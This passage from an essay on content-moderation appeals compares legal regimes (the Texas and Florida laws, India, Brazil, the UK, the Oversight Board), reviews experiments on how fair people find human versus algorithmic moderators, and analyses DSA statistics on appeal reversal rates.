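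Florida's SB 7072 requires a fuller explanation but creates no right to appeal. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a platform that removes or alters a user's post must send her a "thorough rationale" within seven days and say how it became aware of the post. A user who doesn't get this notice can sue for up to $100,000. The law would also give users 60 days to retrieve their data after a platform closes their accounts, which would have mattered more to Ault than a rationale.

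Both laws also limit what platforms may remove. HB 20, for example, forbids large platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they express, with a few exceptions.

### The free speech objection to explaining removals

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting speech and often from forcing people to speak. NetChoice and CCIA argue that a platform speaks when it chooses which posts to show, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. On this view, a duty to explain each removal makes the platform write something it would rather not. The work involved may also lead it to leave up posts it wants to remove. The associations compare the Texas law with one the Supreme Court struck down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). That law made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, which might have led editors to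 stop criticising candidates.

According to the associations' complaint, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech in one quarter of 2021. If a person spent one minute explaining each removal, Facebook would need over 800 full-time staff for that category alone. An LLM could write the explanations for a small fraction of the cost.

Goldman (2023), in *My Amicus Brief in Moody v. NetChoice and NetChoice v. Paxton*, argues that requiring platforms to explain their decisions also makes censorship easier. For example, the Texas attorney general would enforce both the appeal rules and the ban on viewpoint discrimination, so he could search a platform's explanations for signs of political bias and then sue.

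Two federal appeals courts disagreed about the burden. Both applied *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, which lets governments require businesses to disclose plain facts unless the requirement is unduly burdensome. In the Florida case, the Eleventh Circuit thought that explaining millions of decisions a day was too burdensome and would probably deter platforms from moderating. In the Texas case, the Fifth Circuit thought platforms only needed to "scale up" a procedure they already used.

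The U.S. Supreme Court set aside both rulings in July 2024 without deciding who was right. The lower courts had looked mainly at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, although the laws might also cover services such as direct messaging. The Court told the lower courts to ask, for each service the laws cover, whether the required explanations unduly burden expression.

Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* says this probably settles that the lenient *Zauderer* test applies to such duties. That may be too confident, because Justice Clarence Thomas accepted the test only "at this stage", partly because the associations had not contested it in the Florida appeal. They now contest it in Texas, arguing that a platform's reasons for removing a post are not commercial speech.

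Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three of the nine justices, doubted that the burden was so heavy. Many platforms already let users appeal, and many give similar explanations in Europe to comply with the Digital Services Act. Jack Dorsey, while running Twitter, told the Senate that all companies should have to explain their decisions and offer a simple way to appeal them. Alito also didn't see why YouTube would remove fewer comments if it had to disclose its software's basis for removing them.

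This is a good answer on cost but a weaker one on deterrence, because platforms might comply with the European rules and still leave up some posts to avoid explaining a removal. Even so, a duty to hear an appeal interferes less than the law in *Tornillo*, which made the newspaper print a reply, because a platform can reconsider a post and still keep it down. Texas weakens this defence by attaching the appeal to a ban on viewpoint discrimination. A state that required only reasons and reconsideration would have a better case.

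A state law requiring human review of appeals would be harder to defend under the Constitution than one allowing automated review, because human review would cost far more. A cautious American legislature that wants users to have appeals therefore has a constitutional reason to let machines decide them.

### Whether an LLM's choices are the platform's speech

The platforms' argument depends on moderation expressing somebody's views, which is less obvious when software does the moderating. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that if people decide to exclude posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their choice even "without a person in the loop". She was less sure about a platform that asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relies on an LLM to determine what that means. If no human has made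 the choice, a platform may have weaker grounds for resisting a duty to explain it.

Florida made a broader version of this argument before Judge Robert Hinkle, who has handled the case since 2021. The state said that algorithms choose what users see without human involvement. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) reports that Hinkle rejected this in June 2026 because people adopt the platforms' standards and build the algorithms that apply them. He held that the First Amendment still applies when human judgment and software both shape a feed.

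X lost with nearly the same argument in Danny Mekić's case, but the two rulings are compatible. The American ruling concerns whether the company is speaking, which it can do through rules that software applies, while the European ruling concerns whether a person took part in the decision about the particular user.

Hinkle refused to dismiss the Florida case in May 2025 (WUSF's *Judge rejects Florida's attempt to dismiss lawsuit about 2021 social media law* (2025)). In June 2026 he found that the governor and legislators had clearly aimed the law at the platforms' supposed liberal bias (MLex's *Florida loses bid for summary judgment against challenge to social media law* (2026)). But he denied both sides' requests for summary judgment, so the case will go to trial (NetChoice's *Another Blow to Florida’s SB 7072*).

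A court order was still blocking Texas's appeal rules when the associations filed their complaint in August 2025. CCIA says the lawsuits stopped both states' laws from taking effect. An American user's right to appeal therefore still depends mostly on what the platform chooses to offer.

### India

India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require large platforms to try to use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and exact copies of material they have already removed under certain orders. Platforms must provide "appropriate human oversight" of these tools and periodically review them for accuracy, bias and effects on privacy. People must supervise the system as a whole but don't have to check each match.

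The Rules also require a large platform that removes a post on its own initiative to give the user its reasons beforehand and a reasonable chance to dispute the removal. A grievance officer who lives in India must oversee how the platform resolves these disputes. This wording resembles the supervision reading of the DSA, but the Rules lack the DSA's ban on deciding complaints solely by automated means. An LLM could therefore decide an Indian user's dispute under a procedure for which a named person is responsible.

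In October 2022 the government added outside review. A user who is unhappy with a grievance officer's decision can appeal within 30 days to a three-member Grievance Appellate Committee, which should try to decide within another 30 days. The committee's decisions bind the platform, so they are stronger than those of Europe's dispute settlement bodies.

The central government appoints all three members of each committee, although two of them must be independent. People who want somebody else's post removed can appeal too. Suppose a comedian mocks a minister, one of the minister's supporters reports the video, and the platform leaves it up. The supporter can then ask a committee to order its removal. The members might well refuse, but the comedian has to trust that their next appointment doesn't depend on their decision. Having a human decide doesn't protect him from government influence, and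 neither would a more accurate machine that the government controlled.

In 2024 the Bombay High Court took a similar concern seriously when it struck down a different amendment to the Rules, under which a government unit would have identified false online statements about the government's own business. The ruling didn't concern the appeal committees. Since February 2026, platforms have had only three hours, down from 36, to remove a post after a court or government order, which leaves little time for anyone to consider whether the order is right.

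A binding appeal is valuable only if users can trust whoever decides it. EU regulators certify dispute settlement bodies but don't choose the people who hear each case.

### Brazil

Brazil's data protection law of 2018 originally let people ask for review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing that affected their interests. This was broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. If an automated system removed a Brazilian's joke, she could at least have argued that the removal affected her interests, without showing that she had lost work or an election because of it.

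President Michel Temer removed the words "by a natural person" in December 2018, before the right took effect. In 2019 Congress tried to restore the requirement in a weaker form, which would have let the data protection authority adapt it to a company's size and the amount of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed this, arguing that mandatory human review would harm start-ups and make lending harder, and Congress did not override the veto.

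The law still gives people the right to have an automated decision reviewed. If they ask, the company must also give them clear information about the criteria behind the decision, subject to trade secrets. But the law doesn't require the reviewer to be human, or even a different system. A platform could run a post through the same classifier again, although a court might not accept this as a review.

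The main attempt to restore human review in Brazil is an AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill provides for human review of decisions by high-risk systems, but senators took social media algorithms off the high-risk list before the vote. In that form, it would do little for users whose posts a platform removes.

In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court made platforms liable for more of what their users post. It also told them to adopt their own rules that include due process, but didn't require a person to provide it. The ruling makes due process more important because liability gives platforms a reason to remove doubtful posts.

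### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to run a complaints procedure that is easy to use, including for children. If the woman who posted the burnt lasagne lived in Leeds and Facebook removed her caption as an illegal threat, she could complain, and Facebook would have to take appropriate action. She could also complain if Facebook suspended her for posting it.

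If Facebook removes the post only for breaking its own rules, her position is weaker. One provision would still help her if software found the post and she thought Facebook had used that software in a way its terms didn't allow. She couldn't object just because software had judged her. The Act also contains wider duties on enforcing terms of service, but they apply only to the largest services, and only after the regulator, Ofcom, has placed them on a register.

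The UK's Online Safety Act doesn't require a person to decide complaints. Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content deals more with what happens after a successful appeal, advising platforms to restore the post and take steps to stop their software from removing it again. For some hash matching, the code also recommends that human moderators check a suitable proportion of the matches. A UK user who wants a human to review a decision would do better to rely on data protection law, which still requires human intervention on request after a significant automated decision.

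Ofcom doesn't rule on individual complaints, but certain organisations can bring it "super-complaints" about problems that affect many people. This arrangement fits Douek's view of moderation better than it fits the dignity objection. The Act lets ministers require the largest services to offer independent dispute resolution, but only after Ofcom has reported on how well complaints procedures work.

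### International and voluntary standards

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, issued a recommendation on internet companies in 2018. Under the recommendation, companies should ensure "human review where appropriate" because automated tools have a limited ability to assess context. There should also be effective complaint procedures and independent review. States don't have to follow the recommendation, and its reason for human review becomes weaker as automated tools get better at assessing context.

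A more recent text, *Regulating content moderation on social media to safeguard freedom of expression* (Grippo, 2025), has the same weakness. Its draft resolution for the Council's parliamentary assembly calls human moderators the "cornerstone" of moderation, but gives them the decisions that automated systems are "not up to", so their share of decisions would shrink as the systems improved. The draft does ask states to set minimum standards for moderators' training and mental healthcare, which the DSA doesn't do. It would also have platforms give news media reasons and a chance to reply before restricting their posts, while ordinary users would still have to wait until afterwards.

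The Santa Clara Principles, which digital rights groups and academics published in 2018 and revised in 2021, are much firmer. They say an appeal should go to a person or panel that took no part in the original decision, and the revised version adds that the reviewers should know the language and culture of the post. They also say the user should be able to supply more information and receive reasons for the outcome.

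This would give the woman with the lasagne a reader who understood Portuguese, which neither the DSA nor any of the laws above clearly guarantees. Twelve companies, including the owners of Facebook and YouTube, endorsed the original version. She couldn't enforce that endorsement, and Meta's use of LLMs to handle requests for human review shows how easily a company can move away from it.

### How the Oversight Board is set up

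Meta announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board selected its first cases in October 2020. A user whose appeal Meta has rejected can ask the Board to take the case. The members, who come from many countries, choose a few cases, invite public comments and publish their reasons. Meta must follow a ruling on the post itself but only has to respond publicly to the Board's wider recommendations.

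Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't withdraw money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling, and the members serve fixed terms. These arrangements protect individual decisions quite well, but they don't oblige Meta to keep funding the Board indefinitely.

A user whose case the Board accepts gets something close to the human review that the dignity arguments support. Several people study what she wrote and explain their conclusion to her, and they can have the post restored. But nobody has a right to have a case accepted, and the Board hears too few cases to answer an objection that applies to everyone subject to an automated decision.

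The Oversight Board can affect many more people through its recommendations. In 2022 it reviewed the removal of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a matching bank, so software kept removing copies. This was a real version of the mistake with the airstrike video. The Board urged Meta to remove pictures from the bank quickly when users kept winning appeals about them, and Meta later built a tool to detect spikes in successful appeals.

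The Board also persuaded Meta to let people add context to their appeals, starting in 2023. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, and 80 percent of those users added context. Evidently many people want to give their side. But Meta's form apparently allowed much less explanation than the European Commission later wanted.

The Board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". It was meant to be a model for the industry, but no other platform has adopted the model.

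### The rules compared

The table includes the Texas and Florida laws as their legislatures wrote them, although courts have blocked them.

| Jurisdiction or scheme | Right to appeal to the platform? | Must a human decide the appeal? | Outside review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (DSA) | Yes, for nearly all moderation decisions | Disputed: staff must supervise, and software alone may not decide | Yes, by dispute settlement bodies (not binding) and courts |
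| Texas (HB 20) | Yes, for removed posts | No | No appeal body; the attorney general can sue platforms that break the rules |
| Florida (SB 7072) | No, only a right to reasons | No | No appeal body; users can sue over missing reasons |
| India | Yes, on large platforms | No, but a grievance officer must oversee disputes | Yes, by government-appointed committees (binding) and courts |
| Brazil | Yes, for solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests | No, since lawmakers dropped the requirement | Yes, by courts; the data protection authority can also act |
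| United Kingdom | Yes, mainly for removals of supposedly illegal content | Not under the Online Safety Act; data protection law requires human intervention in serious cases | Courts only; Ofcom doesn't decide individual cases |
| Council of Europe (2018) | Recommended | "Where appropriate" | Recommended |
| Santa Clara Principles | Yes, if the company follows them | Yes, someone new to the case | Not required |
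| Oversight Board | Not applicable: users go to Meta first | Yes | Yes, if the Board picks the case (binding for that post) |

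## Experiments on how people react to machine moderators

Lawmakers who require human review often assume that users want it. Researchers have tested this by describing a decision to people, telling some that a human made it and others that a machine did, and asking how fair it was. People rate machine judges in court as somewhat less fair than human ones. For removed posts, studies find either a small difference or no clear one, and people care much more about whether they agree with the decision than about who made it. The main experiments were published between 2018 and 2022, so they measure opinions of algorithms from before most people had used an LLM.

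### John and ModerHate

The largest experiment on speech resembles the parking dispute, in which software correctly removed a hateful comment. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either swearing or hate speech against foreigners, such as Mexicans in the American version. Everyone then saw a notice that the platform had removed the post, which named the moderator as either an employee, such as John, or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice either gave no specific reason, linked to the platform's guidelines, or said exactly what was wrong with the post.

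Participants used seven-point scales to rate the fairness of the outcome and the procedure, their trust in the moderator, and the moderator's right to decide. John and ModerHate got nearly the same ratings. When the notice gave no specific reason for removing a profane post, for example, John scored 0.06 points lower on procedural fairness, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers thought people might prefer a human for hate speech, because judging it takes more understanding of context, but they found no sign of this.

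If most people found it degrading for a machine alone to judge what someone wrote, ModerHate should have scored worse than John even though the removal was correct. The result is therefore evidence against the objectification argument as a description of how people feel. But the participants were bystanders, and Gonçalves and colleagues warn against applying the result to people whose own posts were removed, since a bystander may be keener than the writer to see an offensive post taken down. ModerHate also made no mistakes, and earlier research suggests that people judge algorithms more harshly than humans for mistakes.

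*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) used harder cases. The researchers collected 58 real Facebook posts that might break rules on hate speech, misinformation or incitement, and chose nine, nearly all because they divided people most. Each of 93 American Facebook users saw four decisions, one each by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The researchers chose at random whether each decision left the post up. Participants answered five questions about each decision, including whether they trusted the decision-maker and whether Facebook should keep using it. The researchers combined the answers into a score with a 20-point range.

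The algorithm scored 0.78 points below the contractor, but the margin of error runs from about two points below the contractor to slightly above. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest preference for an ordinary human moderator, though it can rule out a very large one. When participants compared all four processes directly, 51 percent picked the algorithm as the most impartial and 9 percent picked the contractor. But 30 percent trusted the algorithm most, and 34 percent trusted it least.

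### Human and machine judges in court

People prefer humans more clearly in court. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which Americans read about a fictional man called Smith, who always lost his case. In the first, 1,710 people read about his claim for a refund on a $2,500 camera, his request for bail after a drugs arrest, or his sentencing for manslaughter. In the second, 5,086 people read only about the bail case. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. The experiments also varied whether Smith had a hearing and whether anyone could work out how the decision-maker had reached the result.

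People rated the procedure less fair when an algorithm decided, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.58 points in the second. These gaps are 8 to 10 percent of the scale's range, compared with about 4 percent for the uncertain difference between Pan's contractor and algorithm. In the first experiment, the gap was 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, but the increase could be due to chance. So there is no clear evidence that people minded the machine more when the stakes were higher or the decision required moral judgment.

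The type of case affected fairness ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. On average, people gave an algorithm that sentenced Smith for manslaughter 4.4 for fairness, but gave a human arbitrator who refused him a refund only 3.6. They may have thought he deserved the refund. But the shop's terms had also forced him into arbitration, and people may distrust a procedure that a company chooses for disputes with its customers. A platform's internal appeal process is more like that arbitration than a criminal court, so having humans decide appeals might not improve the process's reputation much.

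In six studies reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), people disliked having a machine make driving, legal, medical and military decisions, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. In two of those studies, people objected even when the decision turned out well. In three more studies, Bigman and Gray tried to make machines more acceptable, such as by limiting them to advice or making them seem more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

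Bigman and Gray's experiment best fits the demand for recognition by another person, because people objected to something the machine lacked even when the result was good. Still, deciding whom a car should hit is very different from deciding about a caption. Closing somebody's account for hate speech might be a moral decision in Bigman and Gray's sense, but deleting an advertisement for counterfeit sunglasses hardly is. The participants in the ModerHate experiment apparently didn't think that removing one hateful post required a human mind.

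### Which humans people trust

The expert panel scored highest in Pan's experiment, 1.81 points above the algorithm and 1.68 above the jury of users. The jury and the algorithm scored almost the same. Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to score highest because juries are democratic and independent of the platform. But 30 percent of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 percent thought random selection without careful vetting wasn't good enough.

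Participants trusted fellow users no more than software, even though fellow users are the people most obviously vulnerable to the same kind of decision. This is a problem for anyone who expects users to welcome role-reversible judgment. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that their argument concerns what citizens owe each other, whether or not they enjoy it. That seems fair, but the reply makes it harder to use the popularity of jury trials as evidence for the argument, as Tasioulas does.

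Contractors also did poorly in the direct comparison, where only 14 percent of participants trusted them most and 35 percent trusted them least, often because one person's bias could decide the outcome. Across the experiment, 42 percent said in some form that a group of moderators could be more trustworthy or impartial than one. A right to human review normally gets the user one staff member, who is closer to the contractor than to the expert panel. Pan and colleagues accept that a panel couldn't read every appeal, and suggest that independent experts draft the rules and perhaps hear the most controversial appeals.

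### Mistakes and disagreement

Participants in Pan's experiment judged a decision's legitimacy more by how far they agreed with it than by who had made it. The researchers measured agreement on a five-point scale, and each step up corresponded to a legitimacy score about 1.9 points higher, slightly more than the difference between the expert panel and the algorithm. The gap between complete disagreement and complete agreement was about 7.4 points.

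Someone who complains that a machine removed her post may mostly be objecting to the removal. That doesn't make the complaint insincere, because people can feel strongly about both the removal and the use of a machine. But a platform that surveyed users after their appeals would find it hard to tell whether they disliked automation or losing. If its human reviewers restored more posts than its automated system did, users would probably rate the humans higher even if nobody cared who the reviewer was.

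To find out why people thought the algorithm was less fair, Chen and colleagues asked participants how often the decision-maker would be right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood Smith's perspective, and whether Smith would feel that he could give his side. In a statistical analysis of the second experiment, lower expectations of accuracy explained 29 percent of the fairness gap between human and machine, doubts about thoroughness 27 percent, doubts about understanding 12 percent, and doubts about Smith's chance to speak only 2 percent.

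More than half of the gap came from worries about the quality of the decision, which better machines might relieve. The 12 percent for understanding is close to what defenders of dignity have in mind, and some of the roughly 30 percent left unexplained could be a belief that only a person should judge another person. The analysis isn't conclusive, because it assumes that people's beliefs about accuracy caused their views on fairness, and somebody who hates the idea of a robot judge might call it inaccurate for that reason.

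People had also read that the algorithm could predict with "a very high degree of accuracy", but still expected it to make more mistakes than the human. Meta may meet the same disbelief when it reports that its models make fewer errors than people. Users who have seen a model delete a harmless joke may find their own experience more convincing than an average error rate.

Pan's participants also worried about mistakes. When they explained their choices, 32 percent mentioned how well or badly algorithms perform, while only 2 percent mentioned how well or badly contractors do. A quarter said that software misses the nuance and context of human language, an objection that better models could weaken.

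### Reasons and links to the rules

Participants in the ModerHate experiment also rated how transparent the removal was. When the notice gave no specific reason, the algorithm scored 4.90 out of 7 and the human 4.66. This surprised the researchers, since algorithms have a reputation for being opaque. People may have assumed that software was applying a rule, while a person who gave no reason could have had any motive. When the notice gave the specific reason, the difference nearly disappeared, with the human scoring 5.33 and the algorithm 5.26.

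Giving a specific reason made the removal seem more transparent but not noticeably fairer. When an algorithm had removed a profane post, a link to the platform's guidelines lowered the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.28 points and trust by 0.26, compared with no explanation. The drop in perceived fairness appeared mostly when an algorithm had removed the post. A user who gets a link to a long list of rules has to work out which one she supposedly broke, and may suspect that there was no good reason for the removal.

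In Smith's cases, by contrast, participants rated understandable decisions as fairer, by about 0.3 points in both experiments. Both results can be right, because anyone could see what was wrong with the offensive post, so telling people that it was hate speech added little. Smith's decision-maker used a flowchart, which let a reader check how much each factor had mattered and what would have changed the result. That information is close to the counterfactual explanations that Huang and Grote discuss, and it gives the person who lost something to contest.

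Making a decision understandable improved people's reactions to the human judge about as much as their reactions to the algorithm. People therefore seem to object to unexplained decisions whether a human or an algorithm makes them. This objection supports the DSA's duty to give reasons more strongly than it supports a duty to have a person write them.

### Being heard by a machine

A hearing also raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points in both court experiments, even though Smith still lost. This fits Mashaw's view that taking part in a decision has value apart from the result, at least as a description of what people care about. If people valued hearings only for changing outcomes, a hearing that didn't help Smith should have raised their ratings less, although some may have thought it made the decision more accurate.

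The harder part of the argument from being heard is its premise that only another person can hear someone in the sense that matters. In the algorithm's version of the hearing, Smith spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. People saw some value in this. In the second experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision scored about as well as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The same reasoning would favour an LLM appeal over a hurried reviewer who gives no reasons. But a human who also held a hearing and gave an understandable decision scored better than the algorithm.

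The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the value of a hearing before a human and one before an algorithm, but their estimates leave some doubt. A hearing added 0.47 points for the human and 0.13 for the algorithm in the first experiment, then 0.36 and 0.23 in the second. Combining the two experiments in the usual way gives the human hearing an advantage of about 0.17 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance. People may well think that a machine can hear them, though not as well as a person can.

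Katsaros, Kim and Tyler review earlier research in *Online Content Moderation: Does Justice Need a Human Face?* and conclude, roughly, that it doesn't have to. They argue that platforms can build the main ingredients of fair procedure, such as a chance to speak, an explanation and respectful treatment, into automated moderation. They also think that users who experience enforcement as fair take more responsibility for following the rules. How well this works depends on people's existing beliefs about algorithms, including whether they trust them to be neutral.

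In an experiment reported in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several ways for users to contest unfavourable moderation decisions by an algorithm. None of the appeal designs did better than offering no appeal on how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the decisions, or on how much control they felt they had.

This seems inconsistent with the value of Smith's hearing, perhaps because his hearing came before the decision, while someone who appeals is asking a platform to admit a mistake. People might also expect a court to listen and Facebook to ignore them, as the paper's title suggests. The written appeals support this second explanation. Users contested the particular decision, but some also objected to the goal of moderating content, to automating it, and to the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who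 restores a post can't do much about these broader objections.

Abiri similarly thinks that appeals and court-like bodies can make a platform's use of its power look less arbitrary, but can't justify a private company having so much power over public debate. Somebody who rejects that power may see even a well-designed appeal form as superficial. Appeals can still be useful despite the finding, since they can restore wrongly removed posts even when they make nobody feel better.

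According to *When Is Digital Censorship Permissible?*, users are more likely to want moderators to consider what a poster meant on Facebook, where posts resemble everyday conversation, than on LinkedIn, where they expect more formal behaviour. They also expect this more when someone shares a post only with close friends. By this standard, the woman who posted the burnt lasagne for her friends would have a strong claim to have her meaning considered, because it is her whole defence, and she would be disappointed if either a person or a machine ignored it.

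### Judging someone else's case

The participants in Pan's experiment and the people who read about John or Smith had nothing to lose. Pan's participants spent about 15 minutes on decisions about other people's posts, for $1.82, whereas Jasmine Ault lost 20 years of photographs and contacts. Someone who would let an algorithm remove a stranger's rude comment may feel differently when it closes her own account. People might also prefer an algorithm in their own case, like the woman who might not want a person to look at her mastectomy photograph.

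If a study asked only people who had really lost posts or accounts, their anger about the result would affect their view of the procedure. Chen and colleagues avoided this by making Smith lose every time, so they did not measure how people feel when a machine decides in their favour. Pan and colleagues randomised the outcome, which let them separate its effect from that of the procedure, but their sample was small.

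Attitudes also differ between countries. In the ModerHate experiment, Dutch participants rated the procedure 0.30 points fairer than Americans did, and Portuguese participants 0.61 points fairer. The comparison between human and algorithmic moderators gave similar results in all three countries. But three Western countries are weak evidence about India or Brazil, where people have different experiences of officials, companies and censorship.

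All the experiments comparing humans with machines took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and their participants probably imagined a filter or a scoring program. Many people have since explained a problem to an LLM and received a sensible answer, which could make a hearing before a machine seem more natural. Others have dealt with a chatbot like the one that told Ault her account was permanently gone. It would be risky to assume that the gap found in those experiments has either shrunk or grown.

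A platform could test how people react to machine moderators by randomly assigning real appeals to trained reviewers or an LLM and telling users truthfully which one they got. It would have to compare users who received the same result, since otherwise whichever reviewer granted more appeals would look fairer. It should also ask whether users felt that someone had wronged them, because answers to a general question about fairness mix that feeling with doubts about accuracy. Users whose appeals the LLM rejected would need to be able to appeal to a person afterwards, so that nobody lost an account because of the experiment.

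### What attitudes can tell us about dignity

The dignity objection could be correct even if such an experiment found that nobody minded an LLM deciding appeals. People sometimes accept treatment that wrongs them because they have grown used to it or never learned of an alternative. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument, for example, doesn't depend on whether defendants like robot judges, and they might be even more worried if people had lost interest in judging one another.

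The opposite result wouldn't prove the objection either. Most people in a prejudiced town might call a trial unfair because the judge was an immigrant. Their discomfort would be real, and a court might have to deal with it, but it wouldn't show that the judge had wronged anybody. Someone who appeals to popular discomfort with machines has to explain why it deserves more respect than the discomfort in that town.

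Attitudes matter more for arguments that include a claim about what people think, such as Abiri's argument about legitimacy. Surveys can test that argument even if philosophers agree that an accurate LLM wrongs nobody. Attitudes also matter in practice, because people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to obey the rules. A platform that ignores their views may therefore have more abuse to remove.

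Susienka's argument about degrading treatment is also partly open to this kind of evidence, because it concerns what an action signals, which depends partly on convention. Refusing to shake someone's hand is an insult only where people shake hands. If most users take an automated rejection to mean that they aren't worth a person's time, a platform that knows this and sends one anyway treats them with less respect than it could. If they come to see it as no ruder than a cash machine, as Huq suspects our children might, the insult would disappear. That would not affect Susienka's further claim that a person should bear the moral weight of a serious decision, which no survey could test.

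## How many wrong decisions appeals put right

An appeal procedure helps users if it restores wrongly removed posts, whatever they think of the procedure itself. In the DSA's first two years, users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that had made them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed about 30 percent, or nearly 50 million. This reversal rate, the share of decided appeals in which the platform changes its decision, doesn't measure the share of all wrong decisions that appeals put right, because most users whose posts are removed never appeal.

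### Appeals to the platforms

The blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the appeals in platforms' moderation reports for the second half of 2025. Where platforms disclosed the outcomes, they decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of their decisions, or 39.1 percent. These reports, published in February 2026, were the first under standard rules that have applied since July 2025, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The largest platforms previously used different formats and reporting periods.

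One blogger calculated that sum, and both it and the Commission's total rely on platforms' own reports. The two totals cover different periods and were reported under different rules, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that platforms made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them.

The average also combines very different businesses. The clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5 percent of contested decisions, and Google Shopping 90.3 percent. TikTok reversed 46.2 percent, Facebook and Instagram between 30 and 40 percent, and YouTube only 9.6 percent. The combined rate for these four social platforms is about 35 percent.

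YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is more reluctant to admit them. It may also receive more hopeless appeals. In those six months it imposed 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, over 90 percent of all such suspensions in the reports. But YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded, so this is weak evidence that they were.

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes, so the 39.1 percent rate excludes them. The overall rate would be 28 percent if Google refused them all and 56 percent if it granted them all.

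Platforms can also differ in what they count as an appeal. People who had reported posts on Tumblr filed 153 appeals in the second half of 2025, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, granted one, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid because they didn't contest an earlier decision. The reversal rate is 11 percent without the invalid appeals and less than 1 percent with them.

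The number of decisions users could have appealed is just as hard to establish. Platforms must publish totals in their reports and send a record of each decision to a public EU database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two sources for decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their own rules. Facebook's two totals differed by about 7 percent. YouTube reported 30 million decisions about users' content, but the database contained only 170,000 records from the platform.

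None of these figures separates appeals that people decided from those that software decided, so they can't show whether human reviewers correct more mistakes than software does.

The platforms publish more about whether a person or a machine made the original decision. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU, 81 percent of them automatically, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The automated share was over 99 percent for spam but 11 percent for violence and incitement, the category that would probably cover the lasagne caption. These figures predate Meta's big expansion of LLM moderation in 2026, so the share for threats may be much higher now.

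Even the labels showing whether original decisions were automated are unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions there as involving no automation, although it supposedly made them on the day the posts appeared.

### What the outside bodies found

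Independent dispute settlement bodies handle far fewer cases than the platforms do. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. In the second half, users submitted about 15,000 disputes across all the largest platforms, roughly one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

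The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre made 10,285 decisions, but in 7,378 of them the platform had not supplied the content. When that happens, the Centre usually decides for the user by default, without judging whether the platform was right. In the 2,907 cases it could review, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714, or 59 percent. Including the defaults would raise the rate to 88 percent, but that figure would mostly reflect how often platforms fail to supply the content.

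Jahangir (2025) interviewed the Centre's head, Thomas Hughes, about these defaults for *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Hughes said that platforms sometimes can't find the content and sometimes refuse to share it, for instance because they dispute the Centre's authority to hear the case.

The results varied with the type of dispute. The Centre overturned 52 percent of the removals it reviewed and 63 percent of the decisions to leave a reported post up. The 52 percent matches the Commission's figure only by coincidence. For closed accounts the rate was 35 percent, but the Centre had reviewed fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes. To judge an account closure, it asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and platforms rarely provide it. A European in Jasmine Ault's position might have no such post, and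 if a hacker was involved, the Centre wouldn't take the case.

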